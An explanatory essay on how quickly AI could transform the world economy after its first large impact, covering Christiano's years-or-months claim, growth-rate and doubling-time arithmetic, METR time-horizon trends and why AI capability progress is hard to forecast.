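# How Fast AI Could Transform the World, and Why Its Progress Is Hard to Anticipate

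## The interval in dispute and how growth rates measure it

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern the year by which machines will do some kind of work as well as people. A separate question is how long the world will take to change once AI has begun to matter. Writers on the subject call this period of rapid change a takeoff. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". People have since considered takeoffs lasting anywhere from minutes to centuries.

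Paul Christiano, an American researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), gave a much narrower range in 2022. His post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks that superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone. Christiano agreed with him that the wider intellectual world seems to "wildly overestimate" how long AI will take to get from a large impact on the world to an "unrecognizably transformed world". Christiano thought years more likely than decades, and saw a real chance of months. He added that this makes alignment harder and that nobody seems ready for it.

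Both ends of that interval are vague, but Christiano roughly defined them in a comment under the post. By a large impact he meant something like AI raising gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) by 10%, automating a significant share of knowledge work, or making transformative AI feel near. By a transformed world he meant something like a singularity, the point at which technology changes too fast for any human to follow, or an economy that doubles every one to two years. The tests for a large impact could easily be met years apart. Transformative AI can feel near well before AI raises GDP by 10%, and measuring from that feeling would give a longer interval. In 2022 Christiano thought AI's impact was very small by this standard; whether AI has met it since is disputed.

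Christiano wrote the comment because a reader had mistaken the interval for a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach some level. In the same thread, he had put the chance of a singularity at about 15% by 2030 and about 40% by 2040. The reader could not see how someone who gave only 40% by 2040, which sounds like decades, could also say "years" or "months". The percentages are about when the singularity happens, while "years" and "months" describe how long it takes to follow AI's first large impact. Christiano's 40% leaves a 60% chance that the singularity comes after 2040 or never. If it came in 2050, three years after AI's first large impact, both of his statements would have held up well.

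The word "overestimate" can be confusing because people on opposite sides use it. Christiano accuses others of overestimating a length of time, while critics who expect gradual change accuse him of overestimating a speed, which amounts to saying that his interval is too short. Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano that the wider world expects too long an interval, but they disagree about its shape. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps in capability, a view Christiano calls probably wrong and clearly overconfident.

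### From growth rates to years

Christiano defines his end stage by a doubling time. An economy that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Where the rate comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | The world economy in recent years |
| 9% | 8 | About three times recent growth |
| 19% | 4 | About six times recent growth |
| 41% | 2 | The slower edge of Christiano's transformed world |
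| 100% | 1 | The faster edge |

The start stage, ten per cent of GDP, is a level rather than a growth rate, so its effect on growth depends on how quickly it arrives. Spread over ten years, it raises annual growth from 3% to about 4%, which a statistician could attribute to a good decade. Spread over five years, it raises growth to about 5%. The researcher Tom Davidson, who modelled the whole process in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), treats 5% growth as the point at which something unusual is clearly happening, and uses the time from 5% to 20% growth as one measure of takeoff.

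Another of Davidson's measures comes from a test for slow takeoff that Christiano proposed in 2018. Takeoff is slow by this test if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and doubles over some complete eight-year period before it first doubles within two. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked whether a faster takeoff would be unprecedented. Davidson turned the test into a ratio by dividing each doubling time by the next. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow, and he calculated historical ratios from David Roodman's long-run economic data. The doubling that ended in 1870 took 83 years and the next, which ended in 1913, took 33, a ratio of 2.5. The fastest doubling on record took 15 years and ended in 1977. The latest took 19 years and ended in 2019. Every ratio since 1913 has been below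 2, and the four doublings before that had ratios between 2 and 3. AI Impacts estimates that the ratio plausibly exceeded 4 only around the agricultural revolution.

The ratio between successive doubling times can also be converted into an interval. This calculation starts with a doubling of 24 years, roughly the current pace, and assumes steady growth within each doubling. The interval runs from when output is 10% above where the old growth would have put it to when the first doubling of two years or less begins. With a constant ratio of 2, the next doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 years, and the interval is about 18 years. A ratio of 4 gives about five years, and a ratio of 8 about two and a half. Davidson's illustrative sequence of 24, 8, 2 and 1 years gives a little over six.

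This is in some tension with Christiano's numbers. Davidson reports that Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2, which by this arithmetic gives an interval closer to two decades than to the few years that the 2022 post suggests. An interval of a few years would require higher ratios or a later starting point. An interval of months is even harder to fit. A four-year doubling followed by a one-year doubling takes at least five years, so an interval of months could pass the 2018 test only if nearly all the growth in the first four years came at the end of them. Davidson's own best guess was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2, though he gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8.

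### What AI can do and what it changes

Christiano's two stages both describe the world, while much of the literature measures the abilities of AI systems. Davidson distinguishes the two, using "capability takeoff" for changes in AI abilities and "impact takeoff" for AI's effects on the world.

Davidson's main measure of capability takeoff starts when AI could readily take over 20% of the cognitive tasks that people do, and ends when it could readily take over all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary changes to workflows would pay for themselves and that organisations could make them within a year if they gave them priority, whether or not they have done so. Impact takeoff runs from AI that adds about $5 trillion a year to world GDP, roughly 5% of the total when he wrote, to AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold.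 Ten times recent growth is 30% a year, which would double the economy in a little over two and a half years, so his endpoint is close to Christiano's.

Capability and impact can grow at different speeds. If regulation and caution keep capable systems out of use, and those barriers give way only over decades, a fast capability takeoff produces a slow impact takeoff. Impact can also rise faster than capability if more advanced systems take less time to put to work than their predecessors did. In 2023, Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. He expected deployment to take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, provided that developers had solved alignment. He thinks impact is probably more important than capability and also harder to forecast, and his impact figures leave out several possible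 delays.

Some of the disagreement over speed comes from confusing the first existence of a capability with its deployment or with the onset of social transformation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) draw these distinctions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models largely drafted this survey of the field for the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it. Computer scientists tend to forecast existence, while economists tend to forecast transformation. A computer scientist could predict artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work) by 2030, an economist could predict no major effect on labour until 2045, and both could be right. But some of the disagreement is substantive, since Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training reach very different conclusions from the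 same data.

Christiano's claim about the interval is thus about AI's impact, and GDP is the most convenient measure of that impact. Some critics object that dangerous capabilities could arrive before AI has any measurable effect on GDP.

### Steep curves and sudden jumps

Fast change need not be discontinuous. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that lifts some measure of progress well above its past trend, and expresses its size as the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. If a test score had risen by two points a year and then rose by twenty in one step, the discontinuity would be ten years. By contrast, a quantity that doubles every four months grows more than 500-fold in three years without leaving its trend. Scott Alexander, reviewing Davidson's model in *Davidson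 on takeoff speeds*, compared this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still dangerous to ski.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that smooth progress in AI can look abrupt in the economic statistics, because AI may be too small a part of the economy to move the total until shortly before it dominates. Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for a thousandth of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 3%. For the first six years, total growth stays below 6%. In year seven, AI adds about 10% to what the rest of the economy produces, which Christiano counts as a large impact. Between years ten and eleven, output grows by 45%, fast enough to double in under two years. The interval between these two points is about three years.

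The length of the interval depends on how fast the AI part of the economy grows. If that part grew tenfold a year, output would rise by about 80% in the year after AI reached the 10% mark, and the interval would last months. If it grew by only 20% a year, the economy as a whole could never grow faster than that, and the transformed world would never arrive. These calculations assume that AI's output needs nothing from the rest of the economy, which overstates how much AI could raise growth. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed.

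Christiano's term "slow takeoff" blurs the difference between gradual and lengthy, and many people take "slow" to mean more time. A LessWrong writer who posts as Raemon objects to the term in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), and would prefer "smooth" and "sharp". Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time on average, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Davidson describes the same mechanism, saying that for a given difficulty of building AGI, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because earlier systems did less to help build it.

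The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the same adjectives for a different interval in *Superintelligence* (2014), where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. As *Redefining Fast Takeoff* (2019) explains, Bostrom's interval runs from human-level AI to superintelligent AI and does not depend on GDP. A transition of a few years would therefore be "moderate" on Bostrom's scale and could be "slow" on Christiano's, though the two scales might not cover the same events. If AI had a large impact before it reached human level, Christiano's interval would begin before Bostrom's. Newer forecasts use other endpoints. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the gap between AGI and an AI that, given its own laboratories and factories, could achieve a century's worth of technological progress in one year. We can infer little about Christiano's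 interval from a length on any of these scales until someone has matched the endpoints.

Christiano expects the interval to last years, or possibly months, with weaker AI visibly changing the economy before the most powerful systems exist. Yudkowsky expects capability to rise so sharply that there may be little economic warning. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect no immediate effect from AGI and regard even a long-run economic transformation as uncertain. This fits the view that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change the economy.

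## Why the rise in AI capability is hard to anticipate

How long the interval lasts depends partly on how fast AI's abilities rise, which forecasters struggle to predict even a year ahead, though they have plenty of data. Developers can accurately predict some properties of a model before they train it, and outside groups publish test results soon after its release. But the properties that people can predict are only indirectly related to the ones that would change an economy, and several of the links between them are weak.

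### Smooth losses and sudden abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its training loss measures how far off its predictions are. Loss falls very regularly as developers add computation and data, so they can estimate the loss of a far larger model by training a series of small ones. But they can't tell from the loss whether the larger model will be able to add three-digit numbers or repair a broken program.

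In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases of this kind in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a typical plot, success stays near chance while training computation grows many times over, then climbs steeply. Arithmetic followed this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3, where only the larger versions regularly got sums right.

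In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the jump comes from the scoring. Most of the reported cases used all-or-nothing measures, which give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they rescored the arithmetic by how many edits would turn each answer into the correct one, performance improved gradually with size. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

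Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about the shape of many of these curves, but their result helps forecasters less than one might hope. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for a nearly correct one, so the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters. A forecaster with a smooth measure still has to work out how it converts into success, and at what level. Gregory Lewis makes the general point in *General capability* (2026) that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large gain in ability, or the reverse, at any point on the scale.

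The effect can be large in tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. It has a 50% chance of finishing a task that is ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps long.

| Reliability per step | Steps at even odds | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 98% | 34 | 13% |
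| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, it still fails nearly every time on a hundred-step task. A rise from 98% to 99.9% is smaller in percentage points, but it turns a model that usually fails the task into one that usually succeeds. Someone who followed only the single-step score would see it approach its maximum and might conclude that little improvement was left.

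Real tasks can be easier or harder than this arithmetic implies. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with tools, can run its code, notice an error and fix it, so only the mistakes it misses count. But a single step that the model can't do at all can block a task, however reliable the model is on the rest. A forecaster would therefore also need to know how often the model catches its own errors and which steps it can't do, and a benchmark of short questions doesn't measure either.

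### The choice of scale

Whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down can depend on the units used to measure it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the example of chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI that improves AI. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, and researchers sometimes contrast this with exponential progress elsewhere. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, a more basic quantity defined so that the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. With the usual constants, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points every year therefore improves linearly in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year.

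General measures of AI progress can show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another, and neither description is wrong. Ord finds little discussion of which scale is the natural one, or whether any is. If a quantity grows without limit before some date, so does its logarithm. But when a quantity grows faster than exponentially, its logarithm may not, which is a problem for anyone who wants to detect a takeoff by looking for a curve that bends upwards on a logarithmic chart.

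Lewis goes further and argues that there is no good scale on which to plot AI capability at all. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has a unit of capability with that property. In this view, we can probably use benchmarks to rank models, but not to determine whether the latest one was a big leap or a small increment. This is a serious objection to many claims about capability takeoff, but a weaker one to claims about impact, including Christiano's, because a doubling of GDP has a fairly definite meaning.

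The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is meant to put models from different years on one scale. No single benchmark can do this, because each is too hard for old models or too easy for new ones. The ECI assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that the gap between the two accounts for the scores. Analysts can then compare models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. But like an Elo rating, the index measures relative gaps, so a straight line on the ECI is compatible with usefulness that grows steadily, explosively or hardly at all.

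Measuring capability in hours may not avoid this problem. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord compares this to the mean time between failures, a measure engineers use for machines. If a system's failures become rarer and finally stop, the mean time between them goes to infinity, while the share of correct answers only rises to 100%. Similarly, in the table above, the number of steps a model can complete at even odds grows without limit as reliability per step approaches 100%.

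An infinite time horizon would mean that a system does the kinds of task in METR's collection with perfect reliability, however long they are. Such a system wouldn't necessarily be infinitely intelligent, or even as intelligent as a person. It might be unable to keep learning from experience, or need far more examples than a person does, and another system could be better at harder problems of the same kind. A sharp rise in time horizons could therefore mean either that general ability is starting to grow explosively or that a system is about to master a fairly narrow range of work.

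### Time horizons and their doubling time

METR's chart of time horizons has nonetheless become the most widely cited evidence on the pace of AI. METR times people with relevant expertise on tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI models the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for an hour, since it may finish in minutes, or that it can do any job that takes a person an hour.

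The first results, in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and reported a doubling time of a little over four months since 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The longest horizon was around an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

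The figures of seven, four and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so the apparent steady acceleration may partly reflect the change in tasks. In January, METR published enough detail to separate the effect of the period from the effect of the tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, first collection | Doubling time, enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the first collection's estimates for the oldest models |
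| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The later starting year contributed about as much to the fall from 196 days to 131 as the new tasks and the somewhat different set of models did. The larger task collection lowered the estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for the 2025 model GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones. November's figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is shorter than January's estimate for the period since 2023 and longer than its estimate for the period since 2024. Progress since 2024 has clearly been faster than the old seven-month average, but it is much less clear whether it sped up further during 2026.

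The human task times behind these measurements are themselves uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in the January collection that take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. These long tasks are the ones now at the limit of what models can do. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the November collection are also estimates.

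In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the trend to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The re-analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also make the estimated doubling time wrong.

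The statistician William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) drops the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between about two and thirty minutes, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. On METR's enlarged task collection, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about an hour. Models crossed most of this range between those two releases, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration after 2023. It can't explain gains beyond the first half hour, where difficulty again rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

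Uncertainty about the doubling time affects a forecast much more than uncertainty about today's horizon. A model with a 27-hour horizon needs a little over six doublings to reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That would take about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling, which gives a date in the autumn of 2028, and about 43 months at seven months per doubling, which gives a date in the middle of 2030. An error of 2.3 times in today's horizon would move the earlier date by only about four months. Small differences in the doubling time matter most because they compound, and the estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of starting year.

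Ajeya Cotra's experience shows that METR's time horizons are hard to forecast even for someone close to the field. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in March Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model, and the estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR's longest estimated horizon was 27 hours, close to the original forecast. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours, it would have been above 60 hours by then, so estimates from the old and new tasks evidently don't form a single series.

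The chart also leaves out work whose quality is hard to check, which METR has begun to test separately. It asked models to design evaluations of AI that its researchers could use, and staff graded the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. But there are few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to stay hard to establish.

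Kapoor, who is sceptical of AGI as a milestone, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. He thinks a fuller understanding needs much more of this testing. That seems right, and the shortage of testing makes forecasting difficult. Judging which research direction to pursue is among the abilities that would most affect how fast AI could improve itself, and it's the one with the least data.

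### What drives the trend

A doubling time combines the effects of several causes that can change separately. Developers use more computation each year, and better algorithms get more out of each unit of it. Multiplying the two gives what researchers call effective compute. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a year, effective compute would grow ninefold and double about every 3.8 months. If computation then stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would lengthen to about 7.6 months. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a change in one input could slow the trend a forecaster is relying on.

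In practice the inputs depend on each other. Researchers need computation to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips would probably slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of computation. That growth also depends on how fast companies can raise money and build data centres, and neither can outpace the wider economy for ever.

Since 2024, a third driver has been the scale-up of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures of capability and found it on three, all concentrated in those two fields. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models took without external tools. This may be because developers hadn't been training models to work without tools, but there was also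 too little early data to detect a change. So even if the acceleration is real, it may not extend to most of what people do at work.

Reinforcement learning also started small, which allowed developers to expand it very quickly for a while. If a developer uses 1% as much computation for it as for the rest of training, multiplying that part by ten raises total computation by only 9%. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by five and a half. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the developer's total training computation. In 2025, this was a good reason to expect a slowdown soon, but METR's 3.6-month doubling time suggests that it hadn't arrived by November 2026, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

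People have also overestimated progress. Early in 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments that the same scale-up would produce very fast progress that year, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. In August he reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that there had been no very large jumps, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs far bigger than GPT-4's, and that progress was maybe 50% faster than its historical rate. Forecasters who know that a driver of progress is about to change still can't tell how much the trend will change, because nobody knows in advance how much an extra unit of the new input will improve capability.

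AI's own contribution to AI research may become another driver of progress, though outsiders can see little of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Test scores and useful work

Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not settle how useful the models are to an employer. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and people graded the results against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. The two strongest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

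The weaknesses that Hong describes are hard to test with questions that have checkable answers. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the findings that mattered. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so they may be unreliable judges. Still, two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the models don't fall short on every task.

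This result comes from one employer with a demanding standard, and it doesn't show that the models are far from useful. The value of a score of 82% depends on how much effort the remaining 18% takes. If an employee can correct a draft in ten minutes, the model has done most of the job, but if finding the errors takes as long as starting afresh, it has saved no time. The number of tasks that meet the standard could also stay at zero through years of real improvement and then rise quickly, like the exact-match scores in the dispute over emergence. A low pass rate today is therefore weak evidence that the rate will still be low in a year.

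Ramez Naam, an author and investor, has tried to measure the gap between AI models' time horizons on METR's chart and their horizons on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures published by OpenAI and Google on how their models do on employees' real tasks to work out the task length at which the models succeed 80% of the time. For Google, it was about nine minutes. Naam then used the same models' ECI scores to estimate their 80% horizons on METR's chart. Those estimates were 33 times longer than the real-world horizon for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

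The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam used the ECI to convert one measure into another, and it may not be suited to that. Some of the employees' tasks may also be impossible as described, which would lower the measured horizon. But the direction of the difference matches OpenAI's own account. Newsroom America reports that the company found its models weaker on its employees' tasks than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original collection.

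How much the gap matters for forecasts depends on whether it is growing. At 3.6 months per doubling, a constant factor of 33 to 41 would mean that real work follows the same curve as the benchmark about a year and a half later. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. If that continued, the benchmark's doubling time would be the wrong one to use for real work. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to settle the question, but the internal horizon is probably the most useful quantity that AI companies could publish regularly.

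### Many results at once

AI's performance on real office work has lagged behind its benchmark results, but in research mathematics it moved ahead of them. People who follow AI could have pointed to some warning signs. In 2023 critics were still mocking language models for failing to multiply numbers reliably, and in mid-2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. But a chart of famous open problems solved by AI would have stayed near zero over that whole period.

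Mathematicians and AI then resolved dozens of open math problems within months, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 through 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four.

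Steady improvement in ability can produce a sudden rush of solved problems. Suppose the difficulties of a thousand open problems follow a bell curve, and a model improves by one standard deviation a year. When the model is two standard deviations below the average problem, it can solve 23 of them. It can solve 159 a year later and 500 the year after that. Open problems in mathematics may be bunched even more tightly, because people have already solved the ones within their reach and those that remain are concentrated just beyond it.

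AI can also work through such a stock all at once, which no community of human specialists could do. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 are full solutions, so the model completely solved about 6% of the problems it tried. A score of 6% would look like failure on an ordinary benchmark, but here it was enough for one of the largest single releases in the history of mathematics. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. Lewis observes that for goals such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero can be transformative.

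Only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, which might seem an easy kind of result because a single case can disprove a general claim. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people produced over the past decade.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and a failed attempt does no harm. A model that diagnosed patients or ran a warehouse with a 6% success rate would be useless. The rapid progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can cross a threshold with little visible warning, but much weaker evidence that it will do so in the fields that make up most of GDP.

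### Extrapolating trends without knowing their causes

Despite all these difficulties, the record of 2025 suggests that extending a trend line works at least as well as reasoning about causes. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 56 minutes on METR's first collection of tasks. Extending the trend to August gives about 100 minutes with a seven-month doubling time and about 160 minutes with a four-month one. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 138 minutes. The arguments about reinforcement learning that Greenblatt had found reasonably compelling pointed to eight hours.

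Extending a simple trend might predict AI progress better than a careful argument about its causes, because many things contribute to progress and a forecaster usually notices only one or two of them. When one source of improvement stops producing gains, companies with billions of dollars at stake shift their money and staff to another. The seven-month trend held from GPT-2 in 2019 to the reasoning models of 2025, even though developers changed their methods several times. That record is a reason to doubt forecasts that the trend will break because one method is about to stall or take off.

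The objection is that a trend continues only while something sustains it, so someone who doesn't know what sustains it can't know when the trend will stop. Companies have so far always found a replacement when one source of progress ran out, but that pattern also needs a cause, presumably fast-growing budgets and a growing research workforce. The objection is stronger for longer extrapolations. Going from 27 hours to 54 takes one more doubling of a kind that has happened many times, while reaching a working year takes six doublings, through a range where nobody has tested a model.

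Extending the chart that far may also be impractical. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of expert work, which is expensive but possible. At 2,000 hours per task, it would require 100 working years. Each attempt would take a year, during which the models' horizon would grow tenfold at the current rate. Evaluators would have to estimate the times or use a different measure, just when accurate measurement mattered most.

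It seems reasonable to trust the trend for about a year, with a wide range around it, and to require a reason for expecting it to continue beyond that. For the doublings to continue through 2028, spending on computation would have to keep rising steeply, developers would have to find another method as productive as reinforcement learning, or AI would have to do much of the research itself.

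## Christiano's argument for years, possibly months

Capability trends are a weak guide beyond about a year, so a claim about the whole interval needs other support. Christiano gives none in his 2022 post, where the sentence about years and months is one item in a list of points on which he agrees with Yudkowsky. His reasoning is mostly in an essay he wrote four years earlier and in comments he has made since.

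### A weaker version first

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to make than the technology itself, so somebody usually makes the worse version first. By this reasoning, somebody will build AI that could make the world economy grow by, say, 50% a year before anyone builds AI that could make it grow by 100% a year. He thought the gap would probably last years, rather than months or decades.

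If Christiano is right, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that weaker ones have already severely disrupted. People who expect a fast takeoff tend to picture a fairly ordinary world in which one project suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. Both sides expect explosive growth eventually, but they disagree about how much AI will change the world before then. Suppose both expect superintelligence in 2040. On the fast view, the economy of 2037 could look much like today's, while on Christiano's view it might already be growing by 20% or 30% a year. His "slow" takeoff therefore means that AI has a large impact sooner. It is also very fast by ordinary standards, since an economy that grows by 50% a year doubles in under two years.

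The same reasoning applies to AI that improves AI. Before anyone has a system that is excellent at AI research, companies will be using systems that are mediocre at it. By the time an AI could work out unaided that it would benefit from better chips, engineers would already have been using weaker AI to help design them for a while. Progress would already be fast when the excellent system arrived, so its arrival would change the pace less than one might expect.

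### The doubling test

Christiano's doubling test comes from this view. It requires the economy to finish a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling starts, and an eight-year doubling before a two-year one starts. Without the requirement that the longer doubling finish first, every growing economy would pass, because an economy that doubles in one year has also doubled within the four years ending with that year.

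| Year | Growth in economy A | Growth in economy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3% a year | 3% a year |
| 6 to 8 | 25% a year | 3% a year |
| 9 | 42% | 30% |
| 10 | 42% | 100% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% |

Economy A passes both parts. Its output more than doubles over years 1 to 8, before the two-year doubling in years 9 and 10. It also more than doubles over years 6 to 9, before the one-year doubling in year 11. Economy B fails both parts, because its output rises by only about 42% in the four years before it doubles in a single year.

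The interval is short in both economies. In economy A, the first two-year doubling starts about two and a half years after output rises 10% above its old path. The eight-year doubling doesn't lengthen the interval, because growth is ordinary for five of those eight years. In economy B, the one-year doubling starts about seven months after output passes the 10% mark. So the "years" in the 2022 post fit an economy that passes the test, and the "months" fit one that fails it. This removes some of the tension between the post and the test, but not the tension with the steady ratio of about 2 that Christiano favoured in 2017.

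Christiano has put the chance of a one-year doubling of world output with no earlier four-year doubling at about 30%, which fits his remark that months are a real possibility. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects a much sharper change, gave 70% to a fast takeoff in the intuitive sense and about 85% to one by the doubling test. He evidently saw at least a 15% chance that AI would advance fairly gradually but the doubling test would still count the takeoff as fast. Nobody can score either forecast yet, because world output is still growing at roughly its old pace.

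### Why years rather than decades

An economy that grows by 50% a year is 58 times larger after ten years and more than 3,000 times larger after twenty. For growth to take decades to rise from 50% to 100% a year, AI would have to stay slightly short of the level needed for 100% growth while the economy funding its development grew thousands of times over. That seems very unlikely unless some physical limit holds growth down, in which case growth might never reach 100%.

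But 50% growth already counts as a transformed world by Christiano's 2022 definition, so this gap comes after the interval has ended. The interval runs from AI that adds a tenth to GDP to an economy that doubles every two years. The 2018 essay gives no figure for how long this takes, but a proposal he made in 2023 allows a rough estimate.

He suggested judging the dispute by how much AI earns before growth becomes explosive. On the slow view, general AI systems would bring in tens of trillions of dollars a year by then, so automating the whole economy would look like the continuation of a trend. On the fast view, they would earn less, somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion. He guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and thought they were on track for $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner.

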